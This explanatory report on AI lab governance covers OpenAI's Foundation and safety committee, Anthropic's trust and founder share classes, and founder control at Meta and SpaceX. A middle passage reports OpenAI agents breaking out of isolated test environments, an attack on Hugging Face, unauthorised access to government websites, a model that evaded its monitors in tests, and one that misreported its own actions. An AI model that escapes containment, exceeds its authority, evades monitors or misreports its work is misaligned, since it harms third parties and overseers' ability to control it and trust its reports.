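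Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation said he would remain a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. A second Foundation-only director was required within a year, and his appointment met that requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

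Kolter and Christiano have only two of the eleven votes. If every director attends and an ordinary majority decides, a motion needs six, so they would have to win over four directors who also sit on the company's board. If the motion were to replace that board, those four would be voting against a body they belong to.

Kolter and Christiano have more weight on the committee. The Decoder named its members in 2024 as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman left the committee that year, and it still had four members in November 2025, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. If nobody has left since, Christiano is the fifth member, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. That vote could come from D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

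However, the *OpenAI Report Card* lists D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman as having personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain.

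None of these ties shows that a director has acted improperly. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. A director who qualifies can still lose money or a valuable supplier if OpenAI slows down.

The overlap between the two boards has advantages. The old nonprofit board knew too little about the business it controlled, while directors who sit on both boards hear the same reports as the company's other directors. On safety questions, they also owe the mission the same loyalty on both boards. But if management misleads the company's board, it also misleads most of the Foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people who sit on both boards "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

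### The critics' verdict after a year

On board governance, the *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It judged OpenAI more harshly on safety, because the company had dropped mention of safety from a mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years. The complaint about the mission statement is weaker, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Even Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, counted that commitment as met.

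In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 OpenAI commitments. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was keeping eight more, largely because no public evidence suggested otherwise. It called three potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. This record is better than the coalition's general tone implies, but the eight presumptions show that outsiders can verify little.

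The coalition also pointed to testimony in Musk's lawsuit from Taylor, who chairs the body that is supposed to control the company. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was narrowly about research, but the arrangement he described is very close to the plan the attorneys general had rejected.

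The settlement is clearly better than the first plan, under which the nonprofit would mainly have distributed charitable grants and had little meaningful control over the business. Aprill considers the final terms stronger for that reason. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The settlement compares less well with the structure it replaced, which had capped investors' profits. The restructuring removed the cap, so investors now have more to gain from each release and more reason to resent a delay.

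### Who stopped what in 2026

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has ever slowed OpenAI down. In November 2025 he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. In May 2026 he testified under oath that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback.

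This shows that the committee is active, but not that it overruled anyone, because management agreed. Management may have done so because it knew the committee could compel it, or because the delays mattered little to it. Kolter did not give the dates, the models or the reasons, so it is impossible to tell which.

A much harder test began that same month. OpenAI was running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction from OpenAI's technical report and other public accounts, a team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents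 crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on its servers and copied private files. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Managers and engineers made several safety decisions before the break-in, including when to restart the tests. The committee's approval right appears to cover decisions of this kind, but no public record shows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings or asked for its approval. The committee's only documented involvement came after the break-in, when OpenAI (2026) announced that a review of the incident would proceed "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee".

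OpenAI then slowed down several times. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and held back a larger training run until 28 August.

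Fortune (2026) reported that the new security controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for parts of training. OpenAI told reporters that the controls were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had shown how urgent they were.

*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of these delays, says only that "we" paused and "we" restarted, without mentioning a decision by the committee. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which safety staff read to detect bad behaviour. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI judged the release safe because Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor and because the company had added other protections.

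That judgment may be right, but it is contestable, and the committee can override OpenAI's thresholds in such cases. The public does not know whether the committee's members approved the release, argued about it or asked for changes.

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Days later it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the delay to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its authority or for telling users accurately what it had done.

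So every pause whose origin is known came from staff or management. No public record shows the Safety and Security Committee overruling management in 2026 or earlier. The committee may have pressed for some of these delays in private, and even successful pressure would have looked the same in the public record as inaction. But the delays can be explained without pressure from the committee, since OpenAI had just suffered a public disaster, its own framework called for a slowdown, and Altman was publicly endorsing one.

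The 2026 pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's management will accept delay and expense when it recognizes a danger itself, but a chief executive who chooses to stop is not being restrained by anyone. The Foundation's power is meant for cases where management disagrees with it, and there is no public example of such a disagreement.

The company's own monitoring has improved in the meantime. When a model in training reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four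 firms* reported that they will have access to unreleased models, source code and the researchers responsible. If their findings reach the committee directly, its members can rely less on management's account of its own work.

### Musk's lawsuit and the limits of outside enforcement

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival lab, sued to enforce OpenAI's charitable mission. He accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing the charity" to enrich themselves. He sought tens of billions of dollars in damages and asked the court to reverse the 2025 restructuring and remove both men from their leadership roles, Bloomberg Government reported. If he had won everything he asked for, an outsider's lawsuit would have removed Altman, which OpenAI's own board tried and failed to do in 2023.

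Musk's lawyer told the jury that the Foundation was only nominally in charge and had not hired employees until a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. He rejected the reply that the Foundation had become very rich, saying that a bank robber cannot defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind.

In May 2026 the jury sided with Altman because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). People have a limited time to bring a legal claim once they know, or should know, of the wrong. Musk filed the federal case in 2024, five years after OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary. The verdict did not settle whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

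Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone trying to protect a charitable purpose, because a company rarely abandons its mission in one recognisable step. In 2019 OpenAI's new subsidiary had a profit cap and a nonprofit in charge, so a lawsuit claiming that the charity was lost would have looked premature. By the time the evidence was stronger, the company could argue that the plaintiff had known about the change for years. An outsider therefore has to sue early with weak evidence or risk losing the right to sue.

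Few outsiders could take a case as far as Musk did, because he had helped found and fund the charity and could afford years of litigation. The public is the mission's intended beneficiary, but its members cannot sue under the memorandum, which applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general. A plaintiff with Musk's resources may also have motives other than protecting the mission, and OpenAI told the jury that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

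The lawsuit produced no remedy, but because witnesses had to testify, it made public Kolter's account of the two delays, Taylor's description of the Foundation and much of the evidence about the 2023 dismissal. The company had volunteered very little of this information.

Attorneys general can act for a charity's beneficiaries without showing that they founded or funded it. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control", and he blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If they are proven, they will also raise the question of how much the Foundation's committee knew about the other 79 incidents.

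### A stock-market listing

Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Foundation would keep its Class N shares when ordinary shares were sold to the public. With some exceptions, the company also needs the Foundation's approval to create new shares that vote on directors.

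Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the committee's contractual rights will both survive a stock market listing. The memorandum protects them unequally. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general 21 days before the Foundation consents to losing its appointment right. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but with no minimum period. If the contract behind the committee's approval right changes, OpenAI only has to send him the amended text promptly.

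In each case he could object, but he would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up its Class N shares, and nine of the board's eleven members also sit on the board of the company that would sell shares to the public.

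## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders' voting share

No trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits on the company's board, whereas nine people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust can elect and remove four of its seven directors. But Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing gives its seven co-founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, a majority of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders.

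### The 2023 design

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and justified it by pointing to externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people outside a deal. Someone harmed by a model they never bought can't bargain for better terms the way a customer or supplier can. The company expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue its directors. The company wanted some directors to answer to someone with different motives, and described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder". It expected the trustees to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure managers had reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first to market.

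The trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose matches the company's, including making a profit. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. Trustees who replaced directors over a risky model would therefore need to show that the directors had balanced these aims wrongly. This mandate is weaker than the one in OpenAI's charter, under which directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions.

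Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. The short terms let them reassess one another often, but a trustee who wants to confront management needs colleagues' votes to keep the seat. The trustees must also consult the directors and Amodei, the chief executive, about new appointments. That rule lets him comment on the people who will supervise him but gives him no veto.

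The trust's power to elect directors grew in stages, from one of five board seats to two and then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years, by 2027. The company argued that a young firm works best with few people to consult, and that a gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested design.

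Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees start from a much better position than OpenAI's old directors, who had no regular way to learn about releases. But they still have to know what to ask for, and the people who answer them work for the chief executive.

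The company must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter as it stood in early October. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, goes further and says the trust can stop company decisions. But a right to advance notice is not a veto, so trustees who disliked a transfer would probably have to persuade their directors to block it, or replace those directors in time.

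The 2023 design let the trustees amend the trust by agreement with the shareholders. They could also amend it by agreement with the directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, because after that they would have been making agreements with their own appointees. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong, and set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained seats.

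Only the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. Trustees who fail to restrain the company therefore have little reason to fear a lawsuit, since the company is the most likely plaintiff. The founders could sue trustees who act boldly, if the founders' holdings are large enough to qualify.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its Nasdaq listing, describes a five-class share structure.

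| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company | 50.1 percent on general shareholder matters | None |
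| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class T directors hold four of the seven board seats. Holders of Class F and Class A shares vote together on the other three. Those seats go to Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a director whom the company had not yet named when The Straits Times reported on an early copy of the filing. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board.

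Founder LLC holds a single Class F share, and its members decide by majority how to vote it. The members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Protos points out that any four of them can therefore direct the 50.1 percent voting share, and that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

Amodei does not control that vote alone. Even with his sister's support, he needs two of the other five founders, and any four of the other six can outvote him. They could use the Class F share to remove him from the board, but to dismiss him as chief executive at a full meeting they would need the support of at least one trust-elected director. The founders have kept more of a check on one another than a lone founder with supervoting shares would accept. However, the other six, including his sister, have worked closely with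 him for years.

The co-founders' voting power is greater than 50.1 percent because they also own Class A shares. If they hold a fraction *f* of that class, their combined share of the general vote is 50.1 + 49.9*f* percent. With a tenth of Class A, they would have about 55.1 percent. Financial Express, citing the amended prospectus, lists between 241 million and 246 million Class A shares for each of them. These totals include some options and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares he votes on behalf of others.

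A co-founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The special voting power starts to expire once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. Until then, the number of people needed to direct that power can shrink. If three members were left, two of them would control more than half of the general vote.

When the Class F share eventually ceases to exist, ordinary shareholders will not gain control of the board quickly. According to KSL, the board will then become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms. This structure makes a hostile takeover harder, and Anthropic has long worried about its technology reaching authoritarian governments or criminals.

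The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so the trustees can replace either if the committee neglects its work. But neither has a background in AI research, and the committee is not known to have the right to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

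The audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, while the nominating and governance committee includes Daniela Amodei, a senior manager. Nasdaq would ordinarily forbid this, but Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust elects most of its directors. The trust's power to elect directors, which was meant to restrain management, therefore allows a manager to sit on the committee. Her seat probably matters little for the trust's four directors, because the trustees elect them whatever the committee advises.

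### How the trust could remove the chief executive

The trust can dismiss Amodei only through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit notes. If the trustees learned that he had hidden a dangerous test result, and the four directors they elected refused to act, the trustees could not dismiss him directly.

In late October 2026 the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. Trustees ordinarily decide by majority unless the terms of their trust set another threshold. Three votes would be a majority of either the four sitting trustees or all five seats. The trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October, could require more. If it required two-thirds of all the seats, all four sitting trustees would have to agree, and any one of them could protect the chief executive by dissenting.

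Once the trustees agree, they use their Class T share to remove the four directors and elect four others. The founders and the public have no vote on this. If two of the four already favoured dismissing the chief executive, the trustees would only need to replace the other two.

The four new directors are a quorum under Delaware's default rules, so they can meet even if the other three stay away. If all seven attend, the four can dismiss Amodei as chief executive by four votes to three. He would keep his board seat, because the trust cannot remove directors elected by the Class F and Class A shareholders.

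Every step depends on the trust keeping its seats filled. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops found his seat still empty in October. That left six directors, only three of them the trust's. Those three could at best have tied a vote to dismiss Amodei, and a tied motion fails. They also could not have held a valid meeting by themselves.

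On other matters, loops reports, the charter let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. For about five months, therefore, Amodei could have won a vote even if all three trust-elected directors opposed him. The trustees may have been looking for a good fourth director, but they could have ended this situation at any time by electing one.

If the trust used its majority to dismiss Amodei, the founders could not simply vote the new directors out, because a good-faith decision to dismiss a chief executive would not normally count as cause for removing them. The founders could re-elect Amodei to the board and block any merger or charter amendment that needed a shareholder vote, but neither step would restore him as chief executive.

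The founders' best response would be to change the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is presumably one of the "limited matters" on which the Class E shares vote. Needing the employees' consent would be a real obstacle if they believed the trustees. But if they reacted as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, the founders would get that consent within days.

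OpenAI's employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees would have a formal way to side with the founders while keeping their jobs. The trustees would therefore need to win over the staff at once, which they could do only by showing them evidence. If the trustees kept the hidden test result from the staff, they would repeat the old OpenAI board's worst mistake.

The founders could also threaten to leave together, but anyone who quits can be removed from Founder LLC and lose their say over the 50.1 percent. If the directors dismissed the chief executive, he might keep his vote there unless the reason they gave qualified as cause.

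Money would at first be less of a problem for Anthropic's directors than it was for OpenAI's. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so a board could withstand pressure from a frightened investor. But the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Directors who wanted a long pause would have to explain how Anthropic could meet those commitments without the revenue from new models.

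### How the trust has used its power

The trust has used its power mainly to appoint directors. Its current directors include Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix who is the board's lead independent director. All three have run or helped run large organisations, which makes them harder to intimidate than OpenAI's three part-time outsiders were. They do not owe their seats to Amodei. There is no known case of the trust removing a director or of its directors outvoting Amodei.

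The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of its first five trustees still serving since 2023. The other four were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other trustees as of 21 October. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Christopher Stubbs, the newest trustee, helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating and advises the US government on defence technology.

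None of the four trustees specializes in AI safety, although the prospectus says the trust is meant to have that expertise. Stubbs can probably read a technical safety report critically, and Bernanke knows how to make an unpopular decision under pressure, but the trust has nobody comparable to Christiano, who was a trustee in 2023. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety, though that may be unfair to individual trustees. Trustees who cannot judge a model's dangers themselves have to rely on someone else's assessment, and most of the people who could provide one work for Anthropic.

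The remaining vacancy opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. Still, a rule that keeps trustees from owning shares does little to make them independent if they can hope for a well-paid job with the company afterwards. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce the problem.

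The trust's most important known test came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

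Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to be consulted, but they could block the change only by replacing directors. Kreps, whom the trust had elected, was still on the board at the time. No trustee is known to have objected, and the trust is not known to have removed a director over the change.

The trustees may have agreed with the new policy, or they may have objected in private and lost. A company that stops alone can lose its influence to a less careful rival, and trustees who must balance profit against safety could reasonably accept that argument. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its prospectus, where it commits to admitting outside evaluators but not to slowing down unless the rest of the industry does.

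The change to the pledge made the trustees' job harder, whatever they thought of it. Under the old pledge, they could compare the company's actions with its promises, and a broken promise would have given them a clear reason to act. Now they have to decide for themselves whether Anthropic should stop, and the chief executive can reply that a competitor is close behind.

### Is the trust powerless?

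*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the public could not tell whether the trust had any real power. It relied on Anthropic's announcement and an article by the company's lawyers. Both said that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent, but neither said how large a supermajority. If the figure was low, or a few investors held most of the votes, the trustees could elect a majority of the board only as long as those investors allowed it.

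According to the prospectus, the trust can now elect four of the board's seven members. Public investors cannot overrule it, because Class A shareholders together have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Strategic partners hold mainly Class N shares, which carry no general vote, so critics' fear that a large commercial investor could override the trustees looks much less justified than it did in 2024.

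However, the critics were largely right that someone can still overrule the trust. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees can do so by acting together. A trust meant to restrain the chief executive is worse off depending on them than on outside investors, who might side with the trustees against a reckless founder who was endangering their money. The employees work for the chief executive, and he is one of the seven people who direct the Class F vote.

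The other gap was the trust agreement, which Anthropic had kept private. In October, loops searched the charter and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent, so any provision for dismantling the trust had to be in the private agreement. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might require the trust to elect certain directors. According to loops, Anthropic might release both documents as part of the listing but should not wait until then, because the public has an interest in who governs powerful models.

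Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained it, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. This offers some protection, but the legal duty is lenient, so much would depend on who had elected the directors.

### Stability against accountability

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that a company which may have to give up profit for safety needs protection from shareholders who would punish it for doing so. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the arrangement could impede an unwanted merger, a takeover bid or an attempt to vote directors out. Investors count this as a risk, but it is much of what the company wants from the structure. An activist fund cannot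 buy enough Class A shares to replace a cautious board, even if a delayed release drives down their price.

The founders can also cite their record. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and the prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic equity to charity. The filing says the company chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

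Those decisions are good evidence of the founders' present intentions. Like OpenAI's pauses in 2026, they are weaker evidence that others can restrain management, because management made them itself. The trust exists in case the founders want to release something they should not. Their control of the general vote, which once protected their cautious decisions, would protect them equally well then.

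Protos objects that as few as four people can direct the general vote and that investors must take it on faith that the founders will run the company well. Kahn reports a similar complaint that the founders' shares and the trust together leave the public little say over strategy. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. He also says that the company's core business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A chief executive who believes that has a strong motive to resist a pause.

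The complaint about ordinary investors is the weakest of these. Giving them more votes would do little for safety, because most would want faster growth. The critics' case supports a stronger trust, with a published agreement and a full set of trustees, including at least one who could challenge the company's technical claims. Anthropic could make these changes without giving its shareholders more power. It would have little basis for objecting to the changes in principle, because it described the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI when it announced Bernanke's appointment.

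### What foundation-owned companies do about managers

The closest well-studied parallel to Anthropic's trust is the industrial foundation, a self-governing charity that controls a business. The form is common in Denmark, where a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk through shares with extra votes. Like Anthropic's trustees, a foundation's directors usually have no personal claim on the profits. But the foundation itself receives dividends and loses money if the company declines.

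*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often than other companies. These findings support Anthropic's claim that such an owner brings stability. Managers may be replaced less often because patient owners choose better ones or give them time to succeed. But an owner whom no shareholder can replace also has less reason to act quickly, so the findings are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that trustees will dismiss a chief executive.

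Novo Nordisk shows that such owners can act. In 2025, after its share price fell steeply, the company replaced its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen. Later that year, its chairman and the other independent directors left because they disagreed with the foundation about who should sit on the board, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company. The foundation had enough votes to choose the board, and nobody could reverse its decision.

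Novo's foundation was responding to a commercial failure that anyone could see in the share price. Its chairman had also run the company, so he could judge the managers' explanations. Anthropic's trustees might have to act on a test result that few outsiders could interpret, while sales were rising and the share price was high.

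## Shareholders facing a founder or parent company in control

Dario Amodei needs the support of three other Anthropic co-founders to direct the founders' votes, whereas Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk each personally hold a majority of the votes at Meta and SpaceX. Both companies train frontier models, Meta in its own labs and SpaceX through xAI, which it acquired in February 2026.

### How 14 shares outvote 86

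Suppose a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, each carrying ten votes, and other investors own the remaining 86, each carrying one. The founder casts 140 of 226 votes, or 62 percent. More generally, a founder with a fraction *b* of the shares has 10*b*/(1 + 9*b*) of the votes. Supervoting shares usually become ordinary ones when sold, so selling five of the 14 would leave this founder with 90 of 181 votes, just short of a majority.

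Zuckerberg's position at Meta is almost the same. Railpen's *Pre-Declaration* (2026), a voting statement from a British pension investor, puts his holding at about 13 percent of the economic interest and 61 percent of the votes. His control is even greater in practice, because some other shareholders do not vote. Meta (2026) reported that shares carrying 92.19 percent of all votes were represented at its annual meeting on 27 May. According to *Meta AGM Results*, from the governance newsletter corpgov, Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion votes, or 66 percent of the votes present.

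Musk has a larger majority at SpaceX. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed days before the company listed its shares in June, puts his share of the votes at about 82.3 percent if the banks running the sale use their option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later announced that the banks had done so.

Holders of SpaceX's supervoting Class B shares elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of nine, for as long as any Class B share exists. Musk can therefore choose most of the board while he holds most of the Class B votes, even if other shareholders come to outvote him in the general vote.

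SpaceX's charter also stops the directors from dismissing Musk, because only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) described a letter in which overseers of investment funds objected that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself. Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace them and return. Even a dismissal that lasted a week would show the public that the board had lost confidence in him. SpaceX's directors could vote against releasing a dangerous model, but they could not remove a chief executive who ignored them.

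Both are controlled companies under stock-exchange rules. SpaceX says it will use some of the resulting exemptions, so it does not expect its pay and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors.

### Votes and lawsuits at Meta

Meta's outside shareholders regularly ask for more say and lose. One 2026 proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. It won 26.5 percent of the vote. corpgov recalculated the results assuming that Zuckerberg had cast all his votes against the shareholders' proposals.

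| Shareholder proposal, May 2026 | Reported support | Support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Link executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

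By these figures, the proposal for equal votes could not have won more than about 31 percent even if every other shareholder who voted had supported it. Zuckerberg's votes also decided a board election. John Elkann kept his seat with 82.7 percent of the vote, but won only 44.6 percent of the votes cast by other shareholders. Elkann had missed more board and committee meetings than most directors, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts.

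The lower half of the table matters more for AI safety. Other shareholders wanted more power over Zuckerberg, but most opposed the proposals on AI and child safety. Some may have disliked the wording or trusted Meta's managers to handle the problem. Still, investors risk little by casting a protest vote when they know a proposal will fail, so these results suggest that Meta's shareholders would not have imposed much caution even if all shares had equal votes.

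A group of pension funds achieved more in court, although it took eight years. They brought a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. They accused Zuckerberg and other directors of failing to make Facebook obey a 2012 Federal Trade Commission privacy order. They also alleged that the board had agreed to pay the regulator $5 billion in 2019 to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The directors denied the allegations. Reed Hastings, now Anthropic's lead independent director, was one of the defendants.

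The case began in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. Before the trial, a court ordered the company to open its records, and it handed over 33,888 pages. The trial started on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), this was the first trial of claims that a board had failed in its duty of oversight under a leading Delaware ruling from 1996, and the settlement spared Zuckerberg from testifying.

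Shareholders originally sought at least $7 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal but settled for $190 million, which insurers paid to Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The directors therefore suffered little financially, and the settlement equals about eight hours of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The changes to Meta's governance were more useful. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), Zuckerberg had to give up his authority to decide whether the directors who supervise him had conflicts of interest. Meta also agreed to give a board committee quarterly summaries of privacy problems and to let staff report suspected violations anonymously. These terms give the directors better information, but Zuckerberg can still replace them.

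State attorneys general, not shareholders, won the much larger settlement with Meta over child safety in August 2026. A bipartisan coalition of 51 attorneys general had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading families about the risks. The California Attorney General announced the settlement eight days after a federal trial began. Under its terms, which were subject to court approval, Meta agreed to limit children's daily and night-time use and to restrict teenagers' access to features such as beauty filters.

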